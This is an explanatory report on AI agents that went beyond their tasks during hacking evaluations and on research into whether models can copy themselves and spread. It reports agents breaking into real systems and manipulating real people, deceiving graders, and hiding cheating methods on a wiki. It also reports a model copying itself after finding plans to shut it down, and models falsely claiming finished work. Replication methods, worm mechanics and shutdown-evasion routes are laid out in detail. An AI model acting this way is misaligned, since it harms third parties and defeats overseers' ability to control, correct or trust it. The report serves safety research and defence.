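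No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The agents had permission to attack a simulated network, but they also targeted real people without permission. AISI had not told them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

Some of the task prompts were also misconfigured, so an agent would wrongly conclude that it had to go beyond the task to succeed. Both the OpenAI and the AISI incidents therefore involved tasks that were impossible within the rules or seemed so to the agents. Such tasks do not fully explain the behavior, because in some runs an agent went beyond the task even when it had everything it needed to solve it as intended. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and its evidence so far is mixed.

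The agents left instructions for other agents to find, and tried to plant hidden commands where other AI systems might carry them out. This resembles how a worm spreads, but AISI does not report that any agent copied itself. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) lists human vigilance, the defences of online platforms and agents running out of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) among the factors that limited the agents. AISI acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that human caution stopped them rather than a technical barrier.

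### The Mythos Preview escape and other cases

An earlier Anthropic model had already escaped from a sandbox, but it was following instructions. Anthropic described the test in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks. A simulated user told an early version of the model to try to get out of a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model gained much wider internet access than the computer was supposed to allow and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do, but it did not copy itself out of the computer.

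The escape was the assigned goal, and only the posts went beyond it. The posts are therefore more relevant to the question of unintended goals, though they are much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face. The escape is evidence of capability, because the model, when told to leave, got out of a sandbox that Anthropic had built to contain it.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents had escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. On 24 September, Fortune reported further break-ins, based on research by Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave.

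### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Much of the press described these events as AI going rogue, as in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that the agents were told to hack and simply did so. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security argues similarly that the models in the AISI case were optimising what their makers had rewarded, in an environment that nobody had specified properly. If so, the fault lies with the people who set up the tests.

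Considerable evidence supports this. Both organisations asked for break-ins and removed safeguards. Many of OpenAI's tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and misconfigured prompts made AISI's task appear impossible to some of its agents. OpenAI had also trained its research model to persist and to work with other agents, and the model did both. When OpenAI tested how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, giving the model the instructions and harness of the public ChatGPT product could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

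However, permission to hack one target does not extend to others. An accounting firm's contract with a security tester to break into its server would not excuse the tester for breaking into the firm's bank. OpenAI's agents had instructions to use one vulnerability in one program, on computers meant to be cut off from the internet. Some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway, while others with the same kind of task declined. On this view, crossing the limits is itself the failure, whatever the agent was trying to achieve. Leech and Fraser call the attack the most severe example of misalignment so far.

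Mitchell's objection is stronger in the AISI case, where the agent had open internet access and nobody had ruled out contact with real people. But the task did not require using false identities or pressuring a volunteer who had nothing to do with the test.

The events before July are harder to explain as agents doing what they were told. The agent that tried to compromise OpenAI's package store on 8 May had been asked to complete a spreadsheet. The one that left the first note four days later was looking for a protein database. OpenAI also found that an agent assigned to recreate a piece of software had exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface to copy the original. None of these agents had been told to hack anything. They did so because the obvious way to finish the task was blocked or difficult, and an agent doing routine work such as matching invoices could face the same obstacles.

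The agents kept the goal they had been given, so "going rogue" is misleading if it suggests that they dropped their assignments for purposes of their own. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agent that got into the Modal customer's application reached systems tied to the project behind ExploitGym, which suggests that it was still working on its task after it left the sandbox. AISI likewise concludes that its agents acted as they did to solve the cyber range. But along the way the agents adopted further goals that nobody had intended, such as deceiving a grader or winning a stranger's approval for malicious code.

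## What gets copied when an AI system spreads

The weights of the agents that broke into Hugging Face stayed at OpenAI, so OpenAI could stop the agents by stopping its own models. If the agents had copied their weights elsewhere, those copies would have kept running.

An AI system can spread in three ways, which differ in what gets copied. In a prompt worm, only text passes from one AI application to another. A copied agent has its instructions, memory and harness on a new machine but still relies on a hosted model. If the weights are copied as well, the new machine can run the model by itself.

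| What moves | Size | What the receiving machine needs | Who must keep supplying a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text instruction | A few paragraphs | An AI application that reads incoming text and writes outgoing text | The victim's own model provider and email or chat service |
| An agent's files | About 50 kilobytes | Ordinary computing power and an internet connection | A model provider and usually a hosting company, both of which need paying |
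| The weights | 119 gigabytes for one open-weight model | Enough disk space and GPU memory for the model | Nobody, as long as the machine has power |

### Text that passes between applications

Suppose the accounting firm uses an AI assistant that stores every incoming email and looks up related ones when it drafts a reply. A stranger could email the firm an instruction to the assistant. Security researchers call this a prompt injection, meaning text that an application takes in as information but its model follows as a command. If the stranger also tells the model to repeat the instruction in whatever it writes, the firm's next reply may carry the instruction to a client, whose own assistant then stores it.

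Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, showed that such a chain reaction was possible. They named their worm Morris-II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. To avoid releasing it, they built their own email assistant and filled it with real messages from Enron, the failed energy company whose emails became public. For each of 20 employees, they made a database of 100 emails, plus one containing the worm. The assistant used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write emails on each employee's behalf.

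The worm succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the infected email, copied the instruction word for word into its draft, and added private information from the employee's other messages. When the assistant consulted 20 stored emails at a time, the worm succeeded in about one in five cases where the assistant drafted a reply or expanded an existing draft. The worm succeeded less often when the assistant wrote a new email from a subject line alone, because the assistant retrieved the infected email less often.

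Cohen and colleagues also passed the worm along chains of 20 employees, making sure each time that the model saw the infected email. More than 90% of the worms still copied themselves and leaked information up to the eleventh employee. By the twentieth, between 40% and 80% still did, depending on how many other emails the model read alongside the worm.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such attacks, notes that the experiment showed the attack was feasible, but that nobody had observed an uncontrolled worm on public email systems. The attack requires the victim's application to store the message, retrieve it and act on it automatically. It is often called "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open an attachment or follow a link.

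A prompt worm copies no model and brings no computing power of its own, so there are several places to stop it:

- The model's developer can train it to ignore instructions in emails.
- The application's maker can refuse to store mail from unknown senders, or make a person approve each outgoing message.
- A filter can compare what the model read with what it wrote, since a worm has to appear in both.

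Cohen's team built such a filter. It caught every worm in their main test and raised a false alarm for about one in 66 emails, but it was less accurate on a different set of emails. They did not test it against attackers who knew how it worked.

Since 2024, researchers have extended prompt worms to applications that can do more than write emails. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveys 36 attacks that used prompts as a kind of malware, three of which were worms. One of the worms, a demonstration called AgentHopper, spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes worms that cross from one agent platform to another, again in controlled tests.

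CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI found prompt worms that worked on its own models, while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks devised by GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In the simplest case, an email that appeared to come from a personal trainer's assistant got the model to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, including the instruction. In another case, a model followed a trail of workplace chat messages away from its user's task and then forwarded the message that had misled it. OpenAI reported no sign of such attacks outside its training environments.

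OpenAI's response is to train future models on these attacks. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that outside commentators want businesses to go further and limit which agents can write to files or send messages. These limits would help even when the training fails, because an assistant can't pass on a worm without sending something.

Text can also spread between agents without an attacker. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), which relays a Reuters investigation, describes more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a small German-language wiki for programmers. It says the agents were OpenAI's and used the site to share ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they had done. When administrators began deleting the pages in alphabetical order in June, one agent noticed the pattern and directed others to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

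The wiki notes were not a prompt worm, because no hidden instruction forced agents to copy the notes they read. But like the notes in OpenAI's package store, they could outlast the agents that wrote them. If OpenAI switched off its models, the notes would remain, because only the wiki's administrators could clear the pages.

### An agent that leaves its model behind

A copied agent brings its own instructions to the new machine, so it does not need to take over an assistant that someone else has set up there. The best-known agent that could spread this way is OpenClaw. It is free to download, and *Your Agent, Their Asset* calls it the most widely deployed personal AI agent of early 2026. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that a set of text files determines how each agent behaves. One file describes the agent's personality and values, and the agent reads it at the start of every session.

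*Personality self-replicators*, an essay published on the Alignment Forum in March 2026, argues that such an agent needs to copy only these files, which total about 50 kilobytes. The new machine can download the rest of the software from public sites and send its requests to the same hosted model. In the essay's harmless example, a user tells an agent to copy itself to a rented server. The agent does so overnight using the user's account, and by morning there are two agents with the same personality and aims. This would be worrying if nobody had asked for the copy or nobody was watching it.

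The idea slightly predates the essay. Black and colleagues included agents that rely on a hosted model in their 2025 RepliBench tests.

Such an agent is easy to copy but depends on other companies for as long as it runs. The essay considers four ways to shut it down, each with a weakness:

- **The hosting company can close the server.** This works well for an ordinary web host, but less well if the agent hides its location or runs on a network with no central operator.
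- **The model provider can refuse its requests.** The agent may then switch to another provider, or disguise its requests as ordinary traffic.
- **Banks and payment companies can cut off its money.** Credit cards are fairly easy to block, but an agent might use cryptocurrency instead.
- **Security researchers can exploit flaws in the agent's own software.** This depends on finding flaws faster than the software's developers fix them.

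The model provider probably has the most power in this arrangement. According to the essay, as of March only the most advanced models could keep an agent working over long periods, and few companies offer those. If a provider can identify the agent's requests, it can simultaneously stop all the copies that use its model, wherever they are. That power shrinks as open-weight models improve, because an agent can then run one itself or rent a server that does.

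The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, with scams, spam and stolen computing power rather than a threat to civilisation. Even so, such agents could be hard to remove. Police in eight countries acted together against the widespread malware Emotet in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. An agent could also edit its own files, and the versions that survived best would become more common. The essay offers this as a reason to prepare, and does not report that any agent has spread this way outside human control.

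### Weights that run on the new machine

Once an agent copies its weights and gets them running, the developer and the model provider can no longer stop it by refusing requests. Air and colleagues demonstrated this with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model of about 119 gigabytes. In most successful runs, the agent copied the files directly from the machine it was running on. In a smaller number, it worked out that the same weights were available on Hugging Face and downloaded them. Either way, the new copy ran without any outside service.

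Only the people who control the machine or its network can still stop such a copy. They may notice a very large file transfer, heavy GPU use or an unfamiliar program answering requests. Air and colleagues warn that these signs are easy to overlook at organisations that work with AI, where people routinely move large models between GPU servers. Removing one copy also does not affect the others.

### Why size matters

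A model's size depends mainly on how many numbers, called parameters, it contains and how much space each one takes. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has about 122 billion parameters at roughly one byte each. Developers of the most capable hosted models rarely publish the models' sizes. *Personality self-replicators* assumes 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, or about a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), and calls this estimate conservative.

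Transfer time is a serious obstacle to copying a large model over a slow home connection, but a minor one between well-connected servers. At a home upload speed of ten megabits per second, an agent's text files would take a fraction of a second, the 119-gigabyte model about 26 hours, and a one-terabyte model more than nine days. Between servers that exchange a gigabit per second, the two models would take about 16 minutes and a little over two hours.

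Memory is a harder limit. To answer at a useful speed, a model generally needs all its weights in GPU memory. Air and colleagues ran the 119-gigabyte model on two H100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such GPUs just to hold its weights, with fast connections between them. The accounting firm's back-office server probably has none, so a worm carrying this model could break into the firm but couldn't run the model there.

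The weights of a hosted model must also get out of the developer's computers, where security staff may be watching for large transfers. A thief could try to avoid attention by hiding small pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the answers on a separate server before they leave, and estimates that this would slow such a theft 200-fold, so a two-day theft would take more than a year. According to the paper, the check would have to be one of several defences. It can't protect open-weight models, which anyone can already download.

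### Whether the strongest models could spread

Some experts conclude that the most dangerous models cannot spread by copying their weights. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos was not currently feasible because it would need too many resources. Few machines outside large data centres could run such a model, and their owners would probably notice if someone else used them.

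Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research and worked on the study by Air and colleagues, is more worried. Landymore reports in *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that Ladish warned a rogue AI may soon be impossible to stop, because it could spread its weights across thousands of machines. The disagreement is partly about timing, since Watkins was describing what is feasible now and Ladish was describing what may soon be feasible.

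The main reply to Watkins's objection is that models small enough to spread keep getting better. In Air and colleagues' tests, the newer Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, produced working copies more often than the 122-billion-parameter model. It needed one data-centre GPU instead of two, which cut the cost of renting the hardware from $5–8 an hour to $1–2. It is also below 40 billion parameters, which the research group Epoch AI treats as the limit for a high-end consumer graphics card. Zhou and Freeman's work on household devices concerns even smaller models.

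A strong model might also spread a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could not copy their own weights in these tests, so the researchers had them install Qwen's instead. The hosted model broke into the target and left a smaller model running there. Anthropic or OpenAI could have cut off access to the attacking model at any point, but they could not have shut down the copy of Qwen it had already installed.

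The copy would be less capable than the model that installed it, though it could still have the same goal. When Qwen3.6-27B spread from machine to machine, each agent passed the goal to the next as text by giving it the original instructions. *Persona self replication experiment* suggests that a character can also move between models. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to adopt a persona, then had the persona direct its own transfer to an unmodified GPT-4o and to Llama-3.3-70B, a different company's open-weight model. The original persona had trouble telling the GPT-4o copy from itself, which is only weak evidence that the two would behave alike. The researchers also helped the persona with the transfer.

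Watkins's objection therefore holds for today's largest models, but it does not rule out the spread of smaller ones, including ones that a larger model has installed. For smaller models, Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable over the internet and have flaws the model can exploit. Only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have such GPUs today, but that fraction is growing as companies install more of them. As small models improve, machines that were previously too weak to run a capable model also become able to run one.

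## Tests of whether models can copy themselves

A model small enough to run on an ordinary company's server still has to get onto that server and start working there. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether agents can do this, and the tests have become stricter. The first agents were given a dozen separate tasks, such as installing a model on a rented server. By 2026, an agent had to break into a computer, install a working model on it and, in some runs, leave that copy to attack the next computer. Success rates from different years therefore measure different things, and a high rate may partly reflect how much the researchers did for the agent beforehand.

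### Testing the skills one at a time

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues tested agents for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) using twelve tasks that they considered easier than ARA itself. An agent that could earn money, buy computing power and copy itself in the real world should have been able to do most of them. The easiest task was to find a password in a set of files. Harder ones included installing a small open-weight model on a rented server, making sure the agent would restart after a crash, and tricking a student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a university password.

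Four agents attempted all twelve tasks, three using versions of GPT-4 and one using an early Claude model. They succeeded in 9 of the 48 attempts. All four found the password, but none completed any of the eight hardest tasks. In the best attempt at installing the open-weight model, the agent set up a large server and downloaded some code but got no further.

The agents often wrote sensible plans but then kept repeating a failing command or made up a result. They also understood their own situation poorly. For example, the Claude agent was supposed to make sure it would restart after a crash, but it issued a command that would have shut it down if its real program had been on that machine.

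Because the tasks were easier than replication, failing them was good evidence that these agents could not replicate, though not that later agents would also be unable to. Kinniment and colleagues said they could not rule out that the next generation would be capable of ARA. Improving a model might not take much. In their tests, the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be more helpful and less harmful, without trying to teach it to replicate.

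The AI Security Institute published a larger set of tests, *RepliBench*, in April 2025. The institute imagined an AI system spreading across the internet and worked backwards to the skills it would need. This produced 20 evaluations, each a family of related tasks. In one, the agent has to sign up for a cloud computing account. In another, it has to move a model's weights past security measures. In the most demanding ones, it has to set up a copy of itself that can make further copies, or keep control of a network of machines. The institute ran everything in isolation and simulated outside services, such as payment companies, where it could.

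It tested seven models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when it faced only the hardest versions. These scores measure the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so they can be much higher than its chance of succeeding on a single attempt. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 50% when *p* is only about 7%. An agent renting a server may realistically get ten attempts, but one smuggling weights past a security team may get only one.

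No model passed a simulated bank identity check. The models also struggled to set up agents that would keep running and to get past the more realistic protections on weights. They may have been capable of some of the tasks they failed. In some runs, a model said it had finished a task when it had done nothing, skipped a part that seemed unethical, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on.

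The institute concluded that low scores are reassuring, because a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate in the real world. It considered high scores less informative, since a model might do well on every task separately and still fail to combine them.

### The rise from 5% to 60%

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models of different ages on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%.

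The 60% success rate comes from separate, simplified tasks. To spread in the real world, a system has to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it needed four steps and had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, which are early steps, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The institute considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

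When the institute introduced RepliBench, it suggested that AI systems might not be replicating in the wild mainly because they lacked the ability, rather than the motivation. Models later became better at replicating, but none tried to do so unprompted in the institute's own tests. This suggests that a lack of motivation has also been part of the reason.

A model could distort all these figures by sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The institute has confirmed that models can do this when told to. To check for unprompted sandbagging, it ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. The monitor found no written reasoning about underperforming on purpose, although a few models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. The monitor could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its intention.

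### Copying onto a machine the researchers provided

RepliBench could not show whether a model can complete the whole process, because it scored the parts separately. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tried testing it from start to finish. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) defines success as an AI system creating, without human help, a separate copy that has the same functions and stays running. The team tested two open-weight models ten times each. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded five times and Qwen2.5-72B nine times. The "red line" refers to statements by scientists and governments that list self-replication among the things AI systems must never do.

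The team's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 open-weight models on a somewhat harder task. The agent had to request a second machine, move its weights and harness there, work out which software was missing, and start both the model and the agent. A tester then sent the copy a greeting to check that it answered. The larger models had two hours and the smaller ones 40 minutes.

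Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and the best two succeeded seven times each. Models that scored higher on a standard test of overall ability tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.69). But Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. The team left out hosted models because copies of agents built on them would still depend on the provider.

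These results seemed to contradict reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that their own, generally stronger models could manage only a few of the steps. The Fudan team blames the companies' harnesses, and says the companies published too little about those harnesses for anyone to check. The tasks also differed. According to the team's comparison, OpenAI's test involved a Bitcoin wallet and Google DeepMind's involved a commercial cloud account. The Fudan agents' instructions included login details and the address of a service that would give them a second machine.

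That made the agents' task much easier. They did not have to earn money or break into anything, and nobody was trying to stop them. The "second machine" was an isolated section of the same physical server. They only had to copy files, start programs and respond to error messages, much as a technician would when moving the accounting firm's software to a new server. The experiment still went beyond the earlier tests, because the agents received no step-by-step guide and had to recover from their own mistakes. Some did more than necessary, such as shutting down other programs that got in their way.

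The second Fudan study also reports cases of a system copying itself without being explicitly told to. While working on an unrelated task, it found plans to shut it down and made a copy so that it could continue towards a long-term goal. The AI Security Institute's tests produced no uninstructed attempts, so the behaviour probably depends heavily on how the test is set up, as it did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

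In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous AI properties. They assessed whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered all of that property, and had results that would apply outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed on it, RepliBench and one from Fudan, had conflicting results.

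The two studies' results can both be true of the same model because RepliBench tested more of the process. The Fudan agents could copy themselves onto a machine they already had access to. RepliBench also tested whether agents could obtain a machine, get weights past security and stay hidden, and models still failed at parts of this. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it does not include the experiments that followed.

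### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, removed the Fudan study's biggest simplification in experiments published in May 2026. Their agent had no login details for the target machine. It had to find a weakness in a website running on that machine, use it to get login details, take full control of the machine, and install a model. The researchers counted a run as successful only if the new copy answered questions.

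The tests covered four open-weight Qwen models, which copied their own weights and harness, and six hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had to install Qwen3.5-122B instead of their own weights. The results below are for attacks on the first target.

| Model | Whose weights it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
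| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

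The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% for Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. OpenAI's rose from 0% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 33% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The samples are small. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, while the range for Opus 4 is roughly 2% to 18%. These ranges are too far apart for chance to explain the improvement between the two models.

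Only open-weight models copied themselves in the full sense, so the figures for Claude and GPT do not mean that those models can escape from their developers.

A hosted model did the whole task as one agent, while an open-weight model used one agent for the break-in and a second for the copying. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B and the hosted GPT-5.4 both scored 33%, but given this difference, the scores do not show that they are equally good at every part of the task.

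Counting refusals as failures lowers some of the success rates considerably. GPT-5.4, which refused in more than half its runs, falls from 33% to 15%, while Opus 4.6 falls only from 81% to 72%. Excluding refusals better measures what a model can do, while including them comes closer to what would happen if someone simply asked it to copy itself. But refusals varied too much for developers to rely on them as a safeguard. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, in none against the second, and in 78% against the third stage's targets.

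### Where the attempts failed

The researchers recorded how far each run got, so it is possible to see what held a model back. Qwen3.5-122B started 124 runs against the first target:

- It went ahead in 47 runs and refused in the other 77.
- In 30 of the 47, it gained full control of the target machine.
- In 15 of those 30, it started the second agent, whose job was to do the copying.
- In 12 of those 15, the second agent found the model's files.
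- In 9 of those 12, it got the weights onto the target, and all nine became working copies.

The success rate of 19% comes from multiplying the shares that survived each step:

30/47 × 15/30 × 12/15 × 9/12 = 9/47 ≈ 19%

In half the runs where the model controlled the target, it never launched the second agent, which was supposed to finish the job. This was the largest loss after the refusals, and it had little to do with hacking. If the model had always launched that agent, and the later steps had succeeded at the same rate, it would have produced 18 working copies (38% of the runs that went ahead) instead of nine. Air and colleagues had split the work between two agents because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the break-in used up much of that space. Runs that failed after the second agent started usually did so because this space ran short or a file transfer timed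 out.

These look like faults that a better harness could fix. Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses for the open-weight models and did not tune them for the task, nor did they fine-tune any model to replicate. The newer Qwen3.6-27B also did better overall than Qwen3.5-122B. It gained full control in 28 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse, launched its second agent in 27 of those, and moved the weights in all 27, but only 16 of the copies started. It broke in slightly less often than Qwen3.5-122B, so its advantage came entirely from the later steps.

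The Claude models show the same pattern more clearly. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced two working copies. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and transferred the weights in all 35. The rise in the rate of working copies from 6% to 81% therefore came entirely from the steps after the break-in. We can't judge from these runs whether Claude models became better at hacking over those nine months, because the target was so easy that the oldest model got in every time.

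### Copies that make further copies

A system that can copy itself once might still not be a threat as a worm if its copies arrive damaged or badly set up. Air and colleagues tested for these faults in two ways.

In the first test, researchers saved a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had successfully installed itself, and started new runs from there. The copy had to attack a second target with a different weakness, and it produced a working copy in 10 of 114 runs (9%). The researchers then repeated the process from one of those successes. The new copy succeeded in 6 of the 94 runs in which it did not refuse (6%).

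The later copies took control of their targets more often than the original did, in 94% and 96% of runs, compared with 64% for the original against the first target. The fall from 19% to 9% to 6% came from failures after that point, such as not launching the second agent or not transferring the weights. The targets differed at each stage, so these figures don't allow a clean comparison between generations. They do show that a copy set up entirely by an agent can attack another machine and reproduce.

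The researchers started each of those stages themselves, but in the second test they started only the first. They rented four servers, one each in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the Canadian one. It broke into the American server and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to the server in Finland, and the copy there did the same to the one in India. Each target had a different weakness, and the researchers had not mentioned the later targets in their instruction. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, a little under an hour per copy. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

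This one success shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would work. If each step succeeded 33% of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did against the first target, three steps in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts. Someone who wanted to launch such a worm could keep trying until one got started.

### How the targets differed from real ones

Landymore's article quotes an outside expert who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues accept much of this criticism. Each target ran a website with one known type of weakness that was easy to exploit. The targets had no firewalls to filter suspicious requests, limits on repeated attempts or software to detect intruders. Each website also held login details for the machine it ran on. Real websites rarely do, so an intruder would normally need further steps to get from the website to the machine.

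The instructions also contained the target's address. An agent on the internet that tried to install itself at the accounting firm would first have to find the firm among millions of other possible targets, then get past whatever protection the firm had bought. The Palisade targets also had suitable GPUs and enough disk space, so the agents did not have to search for usable machines, the step that Air and colleagues expect to be the main obstacle.

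They reply that other research already shows AI models getting better at hacking, and that their own work is about what happens once an agent has broken in. The milestone figures support this, since the break-in was the easy part of these tests. The results are therefore much better evidence about installing a model on a machine that an agent already controls than about getting control of a well-defended one.

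Such agents could also exceed these rates. The most recent hosted model tested dates from March 2026, and nobody had trained the models or built a harness specifically for the task. Opus 4.6 would surely succeed less than 81% of the time against a typical company's server, but a determined attacker who spent months improving the harness might do considerably better against the easy targets that do exist. Every agent in the study was following an explicit instruction to replicate.

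### Smaller models on household devices

Few machines on the internet have data-centre GPUs, so it matters whether agents can also spread across weaker machines. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps needed to spread on household devices, but made mistakes when they had to combine them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

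*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test in which researchers built a small protected network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. The researchers had removed a security check from the devices, so they treat the result as an upper bound. They also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Some critics say that the experiments don't show self-replication at all. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), one of their objections is that the model in control was running somewhere else. A self-contained worm would have to run its model on the devices it infects.

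Zhou and Freeman tested that part separately. A model with 9 billion parameters worked out how to run inference on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also connected 15 Android television boxes, which Saxton says cost about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across all of them. It produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 100-word paragraph would take five to six minutes.

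## Experimental worms that run on their victims' hardware

A worm that runs its model on the machines it infects does not depend on a server or account that someone can shut down. In 2026, Guan and colleagues released an experimental worm of this kind into a simulated company network in Toronto, and Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic tested which parts of the process would work on cheap household devices.

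### A week inside a simulated company

The Toronto team's network, FakeCorp, consisted of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers) representing the servers, workstations and connected devices a company might own. Some ran Linux and others Windows. The researchers gave each machine at least one weakness that attackers commonly exploit in real networks, such as an outdated program or a default password.

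The team released the worm from a single machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times. The worm used an open-weight model published in 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU. The team did not train the model further.

| What the worm did | Machines, average of 15 runs | Share of the 33 machines | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% | 82% of attempts |
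| Took control as administrator | 23.1 | 70% | 44% of attempts |
| Started a working copy | 20.4 | 62% | 88% of machines it controlled |

The 23.1 machines make up 70% of the 33-machine network. Guan and colleagues give the figure as 73.8%, but that is the share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified.

The copies made copies of their own. The longest chain in each run averaged about five generations, and two of the 15 runs reached a seventh.

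More than half of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine failed. In 66% of those failures, it had found the weakness and chosen a suitable attack but made a mistake in the code. It could still spread because other copies tried the same machine again, often in a different way. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 69% after two attempts and 82% after three. Retrying helped less on some FakeCorp machines because they were much harder to take over than others. The worm did worst with websites, Windows machines and attacks that needed a password from elsewhere.

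In earlier evaluations, models of this size had seemed too weak to be a serious hacking threat. Guan and colleagues think these evaluations underestimated small models because they gave them too little help. In their view, a small model can often work out what to do next but doesn't remember enough technical detail to do it. It might correctly conclude that a website has a certain weakness, then fail to write the command that exploits it. The Toronto harness supplied reference material when the model needed it, kept a record of what the worm had learned, and divided the attack into stages. The team concludes that the quality of the harness limits such attacks more than the model's ability does. This supports Kinniment and colleagues' warning that someone else could get more out of the same weights with a better harness.

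### Why one patch is not enough

If the accounting firm patched the flaw the Toronto worm was exploiting, the worm would look for another way in, such as a different outdated program or a reused password.

FakeCorp contained both published software flaws and weaknesses that come from how people set up and use their machines. The worm took control in 52% of attempts against published flaws and 55% of attempts against the other weaknesses, averaged so that every machine counted equally. Copies of the worm also shared the passwords they found, so one carelessly managed machine could expose others that were fully patched.

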